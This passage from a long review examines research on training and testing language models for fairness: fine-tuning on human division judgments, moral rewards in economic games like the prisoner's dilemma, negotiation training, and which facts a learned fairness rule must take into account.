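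So a developer who builds such a system partly chooses its fairness criterion by choosing the question. Han and colleagues recommend making that choice deliberately and having the model state which criterion it applied. That statement would need checking, because the criterion a model states may not be the one that determined its answer.

### Fine-tuning that copied the most common answer

Han and colleagues then tried to make two open models answer more like people by fine-tuning them on 1,190 of the human answers. They used low-rank adaptation, the method from the kidney experiment, and tested the models on 310 answers to questions that did not appear in training. The table shows the percentage of answers each model matched. The last column shows the percentage matched by always giving the most common human answer to each test question.

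| Question | Phi-4, before | Phi-4, after | Gemma 3 27B, before | Gemma 3 27B, after | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? (own bundle shown) | 55.7 | 78.7 | 32.8 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Acceptable? (all bundles shown) | 27.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Acceptable? (others' values also shown) | 5.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 64.2 | 79.2 |
| Swap? (all bundles shown) | 80.6 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 16.4 | 88.1 |
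| Swap? (others' values also shown) | 60.7 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 17.9 | 66.1 |
| All questions | 46.0 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

Phi-4's large gains in the second and third rows are misleading. Before fine-tuning it mostly answered no to these questions, and afterwards it answered yes to all of them. Its scores of 79.5% and 64.2% are therefore the percentages of people who said yes. It learned which answer was more common without learning which bundles people found acceptable. Gemma's scores after fine-tuning are the same as Phi-4's in those rows, so it probably did the same.

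Part of Phi-4's overall gain may also come from an unusually low starting point. In the main experiment, where the prompt included the earlier questions and answers, Phi-4 matched 67% of human answers. The researchers removed that material from the prompt for fine-tuning, and without it Phi-4 matched only 46% of the test answers before fine-tuning.

Gemma's accuracy on the two swap questions fell by 54 and 40 percentage points, to below the accuracy of random guessing among the four possible answers. This suggests that fine-tuning taught it something systematically wrong about swaps, or that it stopped answering in the required form.

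The figures in the last column overstate how well any model could do. Each test question had only about four human answers, and the most common of four answers necessarily matches many of them. Even if all four people answered yes or no by tossing a coin, the most common answer would match 69% of their responses on average.

Fine-tuning worked better in the kidney experiment, where the best model's accuracy on forced choices rose from 58% to 77%. Han and colleagues attribute their result to the small amount of data, and Dickerson and colleagues had more than three times as many training examples. But the tasks also differed in ways that could matter as much. All the examples in a kidney training run used the same question, whereas the pirate data covered five versions, with about 240 examples of each. A kidney question described each patient with three numbers, while a pirate question could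 list ten items and four bundles, along with other people's values.

The balance of answers may matter even more. In the kidney data, the preferred patient was about as likely to come first as second, so always choosing patient A would be right about half the time. To do better, a model had to learn how people weighed age, drinking and dependents. In the pirate data, a model could score 64% to 80% on two of the question types by always answering yes, and a single pass through the examples may have taught it little more than to do that.

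Researchers could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily. They could fine-tune a model on only 1,190 kidney decisions to see whether the smaller dataset is enough to cause a collapse. They could also train on a single pirate question with equal numbers of yes and no answers. A simple statistical model given the bundle's share of the total value and the amount of envy would be a useful comparison, as the decision tree was in the kidney study.

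More data would not solve the whole problem, since a model can learn as little about disagreement from single answers here as in the kidney study. Han and colleagues also propose datasets and training signals that preserve the distribution of answers. Four answers per question are too few for this, because they cannot distinguish an even split from 70% agreement.

### Allocators, recipients and judges

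The models' different roles may explain why the third study seems to describe the opposite of the first two. The 2024 models allowed a great deal of envy when asked to divide goods fairly, while most of the later ones rejected almost any bundle that left them envious. An allocator loses nothing when someone else is envious, but a recipient who insists on at least a quarter of the treasure and a bundle no worse than anyone else's is also protecting its own interests. GPT-5.6-Terra applied that strict standard to its own share and also took practically every swap that would benefit only itself, so its strictness as a recipient is no evidence that it would give other people envy-free shares.

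Hosseini and Khanna tested whether having a stake changes a model's answers by giving models the role of one of the people in the four-good problem, with slightly altered values. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't always favour itself. As person 3, it most often took two goods worth 97 to itself and left person 2 with 20. As person 2, it kept only its favourite good, worth 40, and threw away another that it valued at 20. Human participants' answers did not change reliably when they had a stake.

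The tasks also differed in how much calculation they required. A recipient in the pirate study could check for envy by comparing its bundle with three others whose total values were given in the prompt. The allocators had to construct a division from the individual values, and in the study by Cookson and colleagues they had to do so without writing anything down. The 2024 models' trouble finding equal divisions is probably weak evidence about current models, which can easily work through 256 outcomes. It is less clear which outcome a current model would call fairest.

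The problems also encouraged different behaviour. In the questionnaire problems, everyone's values added up to 100, so an allocator had no reason to favour someone merely for having larger numbers. Cookson and colleagues let those totals vary widely, which made the drawbacks of maximising total welfare much more visible. The pirates' totals also varied, but this mattered little to a recipient that compared bundles using only its own values.

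Newer models alone do not explain the change. Han and colleagues mention in an appendix that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was tested in both allocator studies, did not rate even proportional bundles as fair when shown only its own share. A direct test would give one current model the same problems in four forms, asking it to produce a division, choose one from a menu, judge one as an outsider and judge one as a recipient. People would have to answer all four versions too, because their standards may also change with their assigned role.

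## Language-model agents trained on economic games

In the kidney and pirate experiments, researchers fine-tuned language models to reproduce people's answers. Other researchers have trained models on games in which the model's choices earn it points and also affect another player. They aim to teach the model to weigh the other player's interests, including in situations it was not trained on.

### Moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

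In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets none. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on repeated rounds of this game. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous round's moves, but it called the choices "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. The researchers wrote four rewards by hand:

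- game: the model's own points
- deontological: −3 for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, otherwise 0
- utilitarian: both players' points added together
- game and deontological: the model's own points, with the same penalty of 3

The researchers trained a version of the model on each reward for 1,000 episodes of five rounds, using low-rank adaptation and five random starting points. There is no useful baseline because the model had trouble naming either permitted action before training. After training, the version with the game reward defected almost every time. This is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat because it earns 1 point a round instead of 3. It probably arose because training scored each move only on that round's points. The deontological version almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian version learned to cooperate. When the researchers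 switched from the game reward to one of the two purely moral rewards halfway through training, the model partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the choices "action3" and "action4".

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
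| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The utilitarian version almost always cooperated in all of these games. In Defective Coordination, this fails its own goal of maximising the total, because against a random opponent cooperating produces an average total of 1 point and defecting produces 4. Its training game, the prisoner's dilemma, could not have taught it the difference between maximising the total and always cooperating. Both earn the same reward there, because cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the opponent does.

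The deontological version seemed to transfer better, with very few violations of its norm in any game. But the norm refers only to the labels "cooperate" and "defect", so a model can obey it in every game by always choosing "cooperate". In Defective Coordination, obeying it makes both players worse off.

Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned to rely on labels and positions in the payoff table. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish version looked moral and the morally trained ones looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect. The models kept their learned strategies when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. Their choices became closer to random when the prompt gave no payoffs, for example when it asked whether to clean a shared house or wait for a flatmate to do it.

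### A utility function with envy, guilt and morality

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, replaced trial and error with worked examples. They calculated the best strategy from a utility function and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce the calculation. In words, the function is

utility = (1 − κ) × (expected own points) + κ × (own points if the other player used the same strategy) − α × (expected points behind) − β × (expected points ahead)

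The expectations depend on what the agent believes about the other player. The training game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, and the agent was equally likely to move first or second. In one training example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34.

The parameter α measures envy. A first player who cooperates and is betrayed ends up 56 points behind, which feels like losing another 9 points when α is 0.16. The parameter β measures guilt. A second player who betrays a cooperator gains 9 points but ends up 56 ahead, so any β above 0.16 makes betrayal unattractive. The last parameter, κ, represents Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act on rules they could want everybody to follow. It sets how much weight the agent gives to how it would fare if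 the other player adopted its strategy too.

Lu and colleagues set all three parameters to zero for the "rational" agent. For the "moral" agent, they set κ to 0.5 and left α and β at zero. The function's inequality terms therefore had no effect on the training examples for either agent.

Both agents also assumed that 33% of people cooperate when moving first, 28% reply to cooperation with cooperation, and 11% reply to defection with cooperation. If the agent moves first and cooperates, it can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points. If it defects, it can expect 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. So even the rational agent opens by cooperating. Averaging over both roles gives these values for three possible strategies:

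| Strategy | Expected points (rational utility) | Points if both used it | Moral utility (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate when first, defect when second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, copy the other when second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The rational agent picks the second strategy and the moral agent picks the third. Copying earns 1.5 fewer expected points but would earn 19 more if both players did it, so any κ above about 0.07 changes the choice.

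Each agent's training set had 400 such examples with different payoffs and the reasoning written out. Lu and colleagues then ran 50 sessions with six versions of each of three games, two of which were absent from training. In the trust game, the first player can invest with the second, who then either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and if the responder rejects an unequal offer, both get only 10. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

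| Choice | People | GPT-4o before | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate when first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust: share the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
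| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The method mostly worked in the training game. The rational agent stopped rewarding cooperation, and the moral agent's behaviour changed with the payoffs, whereas GPT-4o's had hardly changed. When Lu and colleagues fitted the utility function to the agents' choices, the moral agent's κ was 0.41, up from 0.05 for the original model and close to the intended 0.5. But its β was still 0.44, although the examples used a β of zero.

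The agents did less well on the held-out games. A responder who cares only about points should accept every unequal offer, because even the lowest gives 15 points and rejection gives 10. The rational agent never accepted the lowest offer, while 81% of people did. It also shared the proceeds in more than half of the trust games, where keeping them always yields more. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player in the ultimatum game proposes an unequal split and accepts any offer, but their moral agent always proposed an equal split and rejected half of the unequal ones. Some of these choices look fairer than the theory requires, but they do not show that either agent had learned to apply its utility function to a new game.

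Models' behavior before fine-tuning has also changed since GPT-4o, which was overly cooperative. Lu and colleagues found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated even without fine-tuning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. Training that made GPT-4o more selective about cooperating would now have to make models more considerate of other players.

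### Moral reasoning about written dilemmas

An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that Tennant and colleagues' test games are too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the model had generalised. The results above support this objection, since all five games are two-by-two tables in the same prompt format, and the failures appeared when the format or the best move changed. The new action labels only partly address the objection, because they appeared in the same positions as the old ones. Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence of generalisation, because they also tested their agents as sellers in a simulated market with two firms. The moral agent set lower prices than the rational agent or the original GPT-4o, whether the prompt encouraged competition or collusion. Their fine-tuning evidently had effects well outside the training game, although this test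 did not require the players to divide anything between them.

Instead of games, An and Du used written dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics standpoint and chose an option from each standpoint. The researchers kept 171 dilemmas on which the three standpoints led to different choices, trained on 119 and tested on 50 others.

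An and Du briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to teach it the answer format. They then trained a separate copy for each standpoint with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer gained 3 points if it chose the option that matched the standpoint, lost 1 if it chose the other option, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It could gain up to 2 more points for using words associated with the standpoint. Training lasted at most 150 steps, with four answers per step.

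| Standpoint | Alignment score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores are relative because the formula converts the model's agreement with the three standpoints into numbers that add up to 1. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. An and Du also picked the best score on the test dilemmas, which makes the result look better than it is. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined, and training never improved the virtue-ethics model.

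The order of the options may affect the results here too. The published percentages suggest that, where the standpoints disagreed, the utilitarian choice was option B in roughly two thirds of cases or more, and the deontological choice was option A about as often. A model could therefore raise its score substantially by learning to prefer one letter. Reversing the options at test time would show how much of the gain comes from such a preference. The held-out dilemmas are more varied than Tennant and colleagues' matrices, but they come from the same collection as the training set and have the same two-option form.

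### Cooperating without a rule for shares

The rewards used to train these moral agents give little reason to expect any of them to divide things fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get the same payoff when they cooperate, so an agent can learn to cooperate without having to decide who should get more.

In a dictator game, one player, chosen at random, divides 100 points with another who has no say. Each player expects 50 points on average whether both would keep everything or both would split equally, so the Kantian term is the same for every division. The self-interested term then decides the choice, and an agent with κ at 0.5 and no guilt or envy should keep all 100. In one of the test dilemmas, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while betrayal gave one player 90 and the other 10, an average of 50. The Kantian calculation therefore favours betrayal, and the moral agent's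 rate of reciprocating cooperation fell to 32%, as this predicts.

The guilt term contains a rule for shares. Giving away a point leaves the dictator with one point fewer and narrows the gap by two, so a dictator with β above 0.5 gives until the shares are equal, and one with a lower β gives nothing. Because the term does not depend on who earned the points, equal division is the only kind of fairness it can express.

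Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built Trust-and-Split, a game in which cooperation conflicts with equal division. In each round, two players divide ten coins. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values each coin at 10 and who at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

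Two greedy players who both claim everything get five coins each. Since each has the better hand about half the time, they average 27.5 points each per round. Two fully cooperative players give all ten coins to whoever values them more and average 50 each. This makes each round as unequal as possible, so it is fair over time only if both players get the better hand equally often. If one player had the better hand in eight rounds out of ten, cooperation would give the two players 80 and 20 points a round, compared with 41 and 14 from equal division. Both would gain, but the gap between them would grow from 27 points to 60.

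Piche and colleagues trained several open models on their own rewards with a version of GRPO, and all of them ended up playing greedily. Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but got only 17.5 points against greedy opponents, who got 50.6. The researchers' preferred method, Advantage Alignment, reinforces moves that help the other player when the agent has recently done well and discourages them when it has done badly. Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost only slightly to greedy opponents, 26.2 to 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. Agents from the other six learned reciprocity, but the reward does not limit how unequal the outcome may be.

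Equal splits can also be a sign that agents have failed to cooperate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) counted equal splits in 12.5% of rounds of negotiation between untrained models. Nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than the agents could have reached. The agents had not found out which resources each of them needed.

### Ultimatum and division games as training material

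Several recent projects train language models directly on division tasks, but they mostly reward the model for its own side's share. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for up to 200 steps on each of six negotiation tasks, two of which are division games. In Deal or No Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls whose values are private, and in CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.

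Their reward uses fairness only as a reference point. For each problem, a program finds the most the agent could get from a division that is envy-free and wastes nothing, then scales the reward around that figure. The agent always earns a higher reward by taking more than this amount. For example, if the best such division gives the agent 6 points out of 10, getting 6 earns a reward of 0.54 and getting 8 earns 0.82.

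Training raised the agent's average share of the maximum from 0.583 to 0.656 in Deal or No Deal and from 0.476 to 0.503 in CaSiNo. Training on Deal or No Deal alone raised the CaSiNo result to 0.491. Transfer was larger between two tasks about haggling over a price, but training on scheduling meetings lowered the score in job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311. All these numbers measure how well the agent bargains for its user. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning for reward makes the outcomes of Deal or No Deal lopsided. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards sellers for their own utility, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) rewards traders for the surplus they capture.

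The ultimatum game is a doubtful way to teach fairness, even when the trained agent makes generous offers. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a proposer against a fixed responder in a version with several rounds of bargaining, where both get nothing if they fail to agree. A proposer may learn to offer half only because the responder rejects smaller offers. Lu and colleagues' rational agent always offered an equal split, but it also predicted that responders would reject more than half of unequal offers, so an equal offer was usually the selfish choice.

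In a dictator game the recipient cannot refuse the offer, so fear of refusal cannot explain generosity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this game to find an adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes how much it gives, then tries the same adjustment in ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The method steers an already trained model instead of training one, but the same order of tests would also suit a training study.

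Explicit rewards for fair shares have so far been used with learners much simpler than language models. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), two programs play the ultimatum game and keep one table of expected payoffs and another of expected fairness. They earn a fairness bonus when both receive exactly the same amount, and they choose actions using a weighted sum of the two tables. A language model could train on the same bonus, but it would learn only equal division. To learn contribution-proportional or effort-relative division, it would need games in which the players first produce what they divide, as the students did in Cappelen and colleagues' experiment.

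## What a learned rule of fairness must take into account

A learned rule can respond only to the facts it receives, and training can establish how much a fact matters only if that fact varies between examples.

### Facts available to each system

The table lists the facts that each system received, or that people saw when they gave the answers it was based on. The simulations with otters, minerals and traffic have no column because their welfare functions depended only on how much each party got.

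| Fact | Voting game | Common pool | Tetris robot | Bakery robot | Kidney choices | Language models dividing goods | Language models playing games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | coins given | units returned | score | – | – | – | – |
| Capacity | endowment | units offered | – | measured speed | – | – | – |
| Effort | fraction given | fraction returned | – | – | – | – | – |
| Need | – | – | – | – | health, waiting time | refugee setting | – |
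| Dependents | – | – | – | – | number | – | – |
| Prior advantage | endowment | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Past conduct | – | earlier rounds | earlier scores | – | drinking, crimes | – | last move |
| Size of the pool | fund | pool | – | – | – | total value | – |
| Prior agreement | – | – | – | – | – | – | messages, in some games |
| Relationship | – | – | – | – | – | siblings, rivals | – |
| Judge's own position | voter's payout | – | – | – | – | recipient's role | player's role |

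The kidney column combines several surveys, none of which included all of these facts. The Tetris column is short because Claure and colleagues' algorithm received only one number for each player, the average score per turn divided by 300. It used that number as a measure of skill, so it could not distinguish a good player who had stopped trying from a poor player who was trying hard.

No column includes both need and contribution to what is being divided. Suppose Ana brought six crates of apples and Ben brought two, but Ben was the one with a household of five. None of these systems had data that would help it weigh his need against her contribution. Such data can be collected, since Gilgen and Zangger varied both need and merit in a Swiss survey that asked people to set hospital pay.

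### What people respond to

The bakery robot's fair-equity metric is based on equity theory, which J. Stacy Adams and other social psychologists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (Konow, 2003) reviews the evidence and finds that people often divide proportionally in simple cases. When 295 people divided 1,200 dollars between two grocery store managers, one of whom had worked twice as many hours, 85% chose 800 and 400. But the original theory lets people count anything as an input, so Konow objects that no result could refute it.

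In *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*, Konow (1996) proposed the accountability principle, under which a fair share should vary with things a person can influence, such as work effort, but not with things they can't, such as a physical handicap. In a later experiment, students prepared letters for mailing, and a third person, paid a fixed fee, divided each pair's earnings. When the students earned the same rate per letter but prepared different numbers, the average division was proportional to earnings. When everyone prepared ten letters but the experimenters had set different rates, 87% of the dividers split the money equally.

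Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the players in their investment experiment believed in equal division, 38.1% in division relative to effort and 18.4% in division in proportion to contribution. They could not read these views directly from the offers, because the players were dividing their own joint income and most favoured themselves. A player who produces 600 of a pair's 1,000 kroner and claims 700 may believe in equal division and be taking 200 extra, or believe in division in proportion to contribution and be taking 100 extra.

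A second pairing can distinguish the two because, in the economists' model, the extra amount depends only on how selfish the player is and how much money there is. If the same player produces 400 of another 1,000 kroner, the believer in equal division again claims 700, while the other claims 500. Average generosity cannot distinguish between ideals. If an ideal gives one player m of a total X, that player should offer X − m and the other should offer m, so the average fair offer is X/2 under every ideal.

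The relationship between the parties also affects which principle people apply. Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that people favour contribution when they mainly want economic output, equality when they want good relations, and need when they care most about one another's welfare. A team that must finish a job and then keep working together has at least two of these aims. Group membership also matters. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people with more exposure to war were more egalitarian towards their own group, but not towards outsiders.

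People also give weight to existing terms, even when nobody has promised to keep them. Konow's review includes a survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which 91% of respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move. When the landlord's costs had risen substantially, 75% thought an increase was fair. Konow then asked about a landlord who could absorb higher costs and still make a profit, and whose tenants had nowhere else to go. Only 38% approved of an increase in that case, and 12% approved when the landlord was well-to-do and most of the tenants were too ill to move. An allocator given only the rent and the change in costs could not distinguish the last three cases.

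Finally, people's judgements of fairness can depend on whether the outcome affects them. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to choose one drink to serve to two guests. In one example, the four drinks gave the guests happiness of 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12. The first has the smallest gap between the guests, the second is best for the worse-off guest, the third has the highest total and the fourth makes one guest happiest. Across many such problems, concern for the worse-off guest best explained people's choices, but they favoured the highest total more when told that they would be affected themselves. Gates and colleagues deliberately left out need and merit, so the result might change if one guest had paid for the drinks.

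Self-interest can also lead people to pick whichever principle of fairness suits them, but the players Cappelen and colleagues studied apparently did not do this, even though they were selfish. The researchers calculated that a player who did could justify an average claim of 59.3% when the principles might disagree, compared with 50% when they all agreed. The players actually claimed 73% and 71%, which is not a reliable difference.

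### Views in 60 countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tested how more than 65,000 people in 60 countries respond to luck and merit. Each participant decided the pay of two real workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. The participant could leave the money alone, move $1.50 to the other worker or divide the money equally. For some pairs, a lottery had decided who earned the money. For others, the more productive worker had earned it. In a third version, a lottery decided, but half of any money taken from the winner was lost.

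Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports how much inequality people left in place on average, on a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker kept everything). The average was 0.366 after a lottery, 0.417 after a lottery when redistribution was costly, and 0.678 when the better worker had earned the money. The source of the inequality therefore mattered far more than the cost of correcting it.

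These averages hide large differences between countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a summary of the study as published in September 2026, says that the merit-based view is most common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. Within the West, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. Similar proportions in both countries distinguish merit from luck, but more Americans accept both kinds of inequality and more Norwegians accept neither.

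People also disagree about advantages that exist before anyone starts work. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reports that 38.7% of respondents wanted to redistribute initial opportunities and 35.2% wanted no redistribution. A system can represent the first view only if it has data on where people started. The system in the voting game had this data, because the endowment was the prior advantage.

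### Why equal endowments hide the difference between two rules

In the voting game, player i has an endowment eᵢ and contributes cᵢ, and the allocator pays out 1.6·C, where C is the sum of the contributions. Suppose every player has the same endowment e. Each then gives a fraction cᵢ/e, and the fractions add up to C/e. Effort-relative division pays player i

1.6·C × (cᵢ/e) / (C/e) = 1.6·cᵢ

This is exactly the contribution-proportional payout. The endowment cancels whatever the players contribute and however many there are.

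People may believe in contribution-proportional division or in effort-relative division. If all the training groups have equal endowments, both hypotheses predict the same fair payouts. Given the same assumptions about noise and self-interest, they also predict the same probability for every vote, comparison or rating, so a researcher who started out 70% sure of one hypothesis will still be 70% sure after a million answers.

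One can also work out which examples do separate the rules. Let P be the sum of the fractions contributed. If the two rules pay a contributor the same amount, then

1.6·cᵢ = 1.6·C × (cᵢ/eᵢ) / P

Dividing both sides by 1.6·cᵢ and rearranging gives eᵢ = C/P. The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so the rules agree for all players only if all contributors have the same endowment. An example therefore distinguishes the two rules exactly when at least two contributors have different endowments.

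With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and contributions of 5, 4, 4 and 4, contribution-proportional division pays the head player 8.0 coins and effort-relative division pays 3.9. Other rules are also consistent with equal-endowment data. One family of rules pays each player in proportion to cᵢ/eᵢˢ. Setting s to 0 gives contribution-proportional division and setting it to 1 gives effort-relative division, but with equal endowments every value of s gives the same payouts. In the unequal round, the head player gets 13.9 coins if s is −1, 5.7 if it is 0.5 and 1.7 if it is 2. A network could fit equal-endowment training data perfectly and then pay any of these amounts, depending on factors such as its starting weights.

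The next table shows the first player's payout in five possible training examples.

| Endowments | Contributions | Contribution-proportional | Effort-relative | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 10, 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 16.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

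Although endowments are unequal in the example where the head player gives nothing, it does not separate contribution-proportional from effort-relative division, because the three contributors all have 4 coins. Effort-relative division gives a different split from the other two rules when everyone gives 4 coins, and contribution-proportional division does when everyone gives all their coins. A training set with both kinds of example can therefore distinguish all three rules. The last example separates all three at once, but contribution-proportional and equal division differ by only 1.2 coins, which could take many noisy answers to detect.

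Who answers also matters. In the last three examples, tail players earn more under effort-relative division than under contribution-proportional division, so their votes for effort-relative division may reflect either principle or self-interest. Answers from outsiders, or from head players who vote against their own earnings, would be better evidence of principle.

Experiments on people can have the same gap. Of the 190 situations that Cappelen and colleagues studied, only 96 could separate effort-relative from contribution-proportional division, because in the others both players had the same rate of return. Almås and colleagues describe an experiment in which Norwegian 15-year-olds either split two workers' earnings equally or left them as they were. These choices identified the egalitarians but could not distinguish people who reward merit from people who accept any inequality.

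The 60-country study does make that distinction, but it does not separate contribution from effort. People knew which worker had produced more, but not how much each could have produced. Someone who left the more productive worker with all 6 dollars may have been rewarding output or may have assumed that higher output meant greater effort.

### Twenty people explain their kidney choices

A system may have the right facts and still combine them wrongly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 people in the United States who imagined sitting on a hospital committee. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their reasoning as they decided.

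Half of the participants transformed a fact before using it. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one of these three could not weigh the suffering of one child against that of two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some ignored any difference they considered small. Two said that child dependents matter only when the patient or the children are young, so the importance of one fact depended on another.

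A weighted sum with one weight per dependent cannot represent the view of someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Suppose this person chooses a patient with dependents over an otherwise equal patient without them 88% of the time, and chooses at random between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two. If a program is trained on equal numbers of comparisons between none and one, one and two, and none and two, the best single weight is about 0.9. The model then predicts that the patient with more dependents wins 71% of the time both for none against one and for one against two, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. More answers of the same kind would not correct these errors, but a separate feature for having any dependents would.

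People in the interviews also gave different reasons for the same choice. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they feared for the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for past behaviour. A survey that describes only drinking before diagnosis cannot separate these views, just as equal endowments cannot separate the two payout rules. Including patients who have since stopped drinking would help, because people worried about the kidney should mind those patients' history much less.

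Four of the 20 people changed their minds as they talked. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their judgements. Most liked the idea of giving each fact a weight, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much.

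Twenty interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The researchers chose two of the pairs because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, so the interviews probably overstate how hard people find a typical choice. People may also invent reasons after choosing. Still, a designer can test the reasons by adding thresholds and interactions to a model and checking whether it predicts new choices better. The interviews also support fitting a separate model to each person, because people differed both in how they used each fact and in how much weight they gave it.

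### Hidden effort, claimed need and improper facts

People often can't see how much effort others made, so they have to guess. In *Fairness and limited information*, Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022) studied how people who want to reward merit behave when they know little about the source of an inequality. If the only clue to who worked harder is who earned more, someone who ignores it will split the money equally, as an egalitarian would, while someone who treats it as proof will accept every difference in earnings, as a libertarian would. They conclude that mistakes in weighing evidence may explain as much about people's acceptance of inequality as differences in their values.

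A reward model fitted to such choices could therefore infer three principles from a group that holds only one. Researchers can avoid this by telling people exactly how an inequality arose, or by asking them what they think caused it and giving the model their answers as well.

Capacity is easy to observe in a laboratory because the experimenters assign it, but elsewhere people may hide it. Effort-relative division paid Ana 40 euros because she brought six of her twelve crates. If she claims that her trees produced only six, she appears to have given everything and gets 60. Division by household size is just as easy to exploit. It paid Ben 20 euros, but if he falsely claims that four relatives live with him, he also gets 60, and Ana, whose household has five people, gets 40 less.

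A rule that gives weight to a claim nobody can check rewards people for making it. A designer can verify claims, rely on records that the recipient does not control, or give doubtful information less weight. In kidney allocation, a registry holds the waiting list, while information about drinking depends more on what patients tell their doctors. But giving less weight to reported need also reduces the shares of people who report it honestly.

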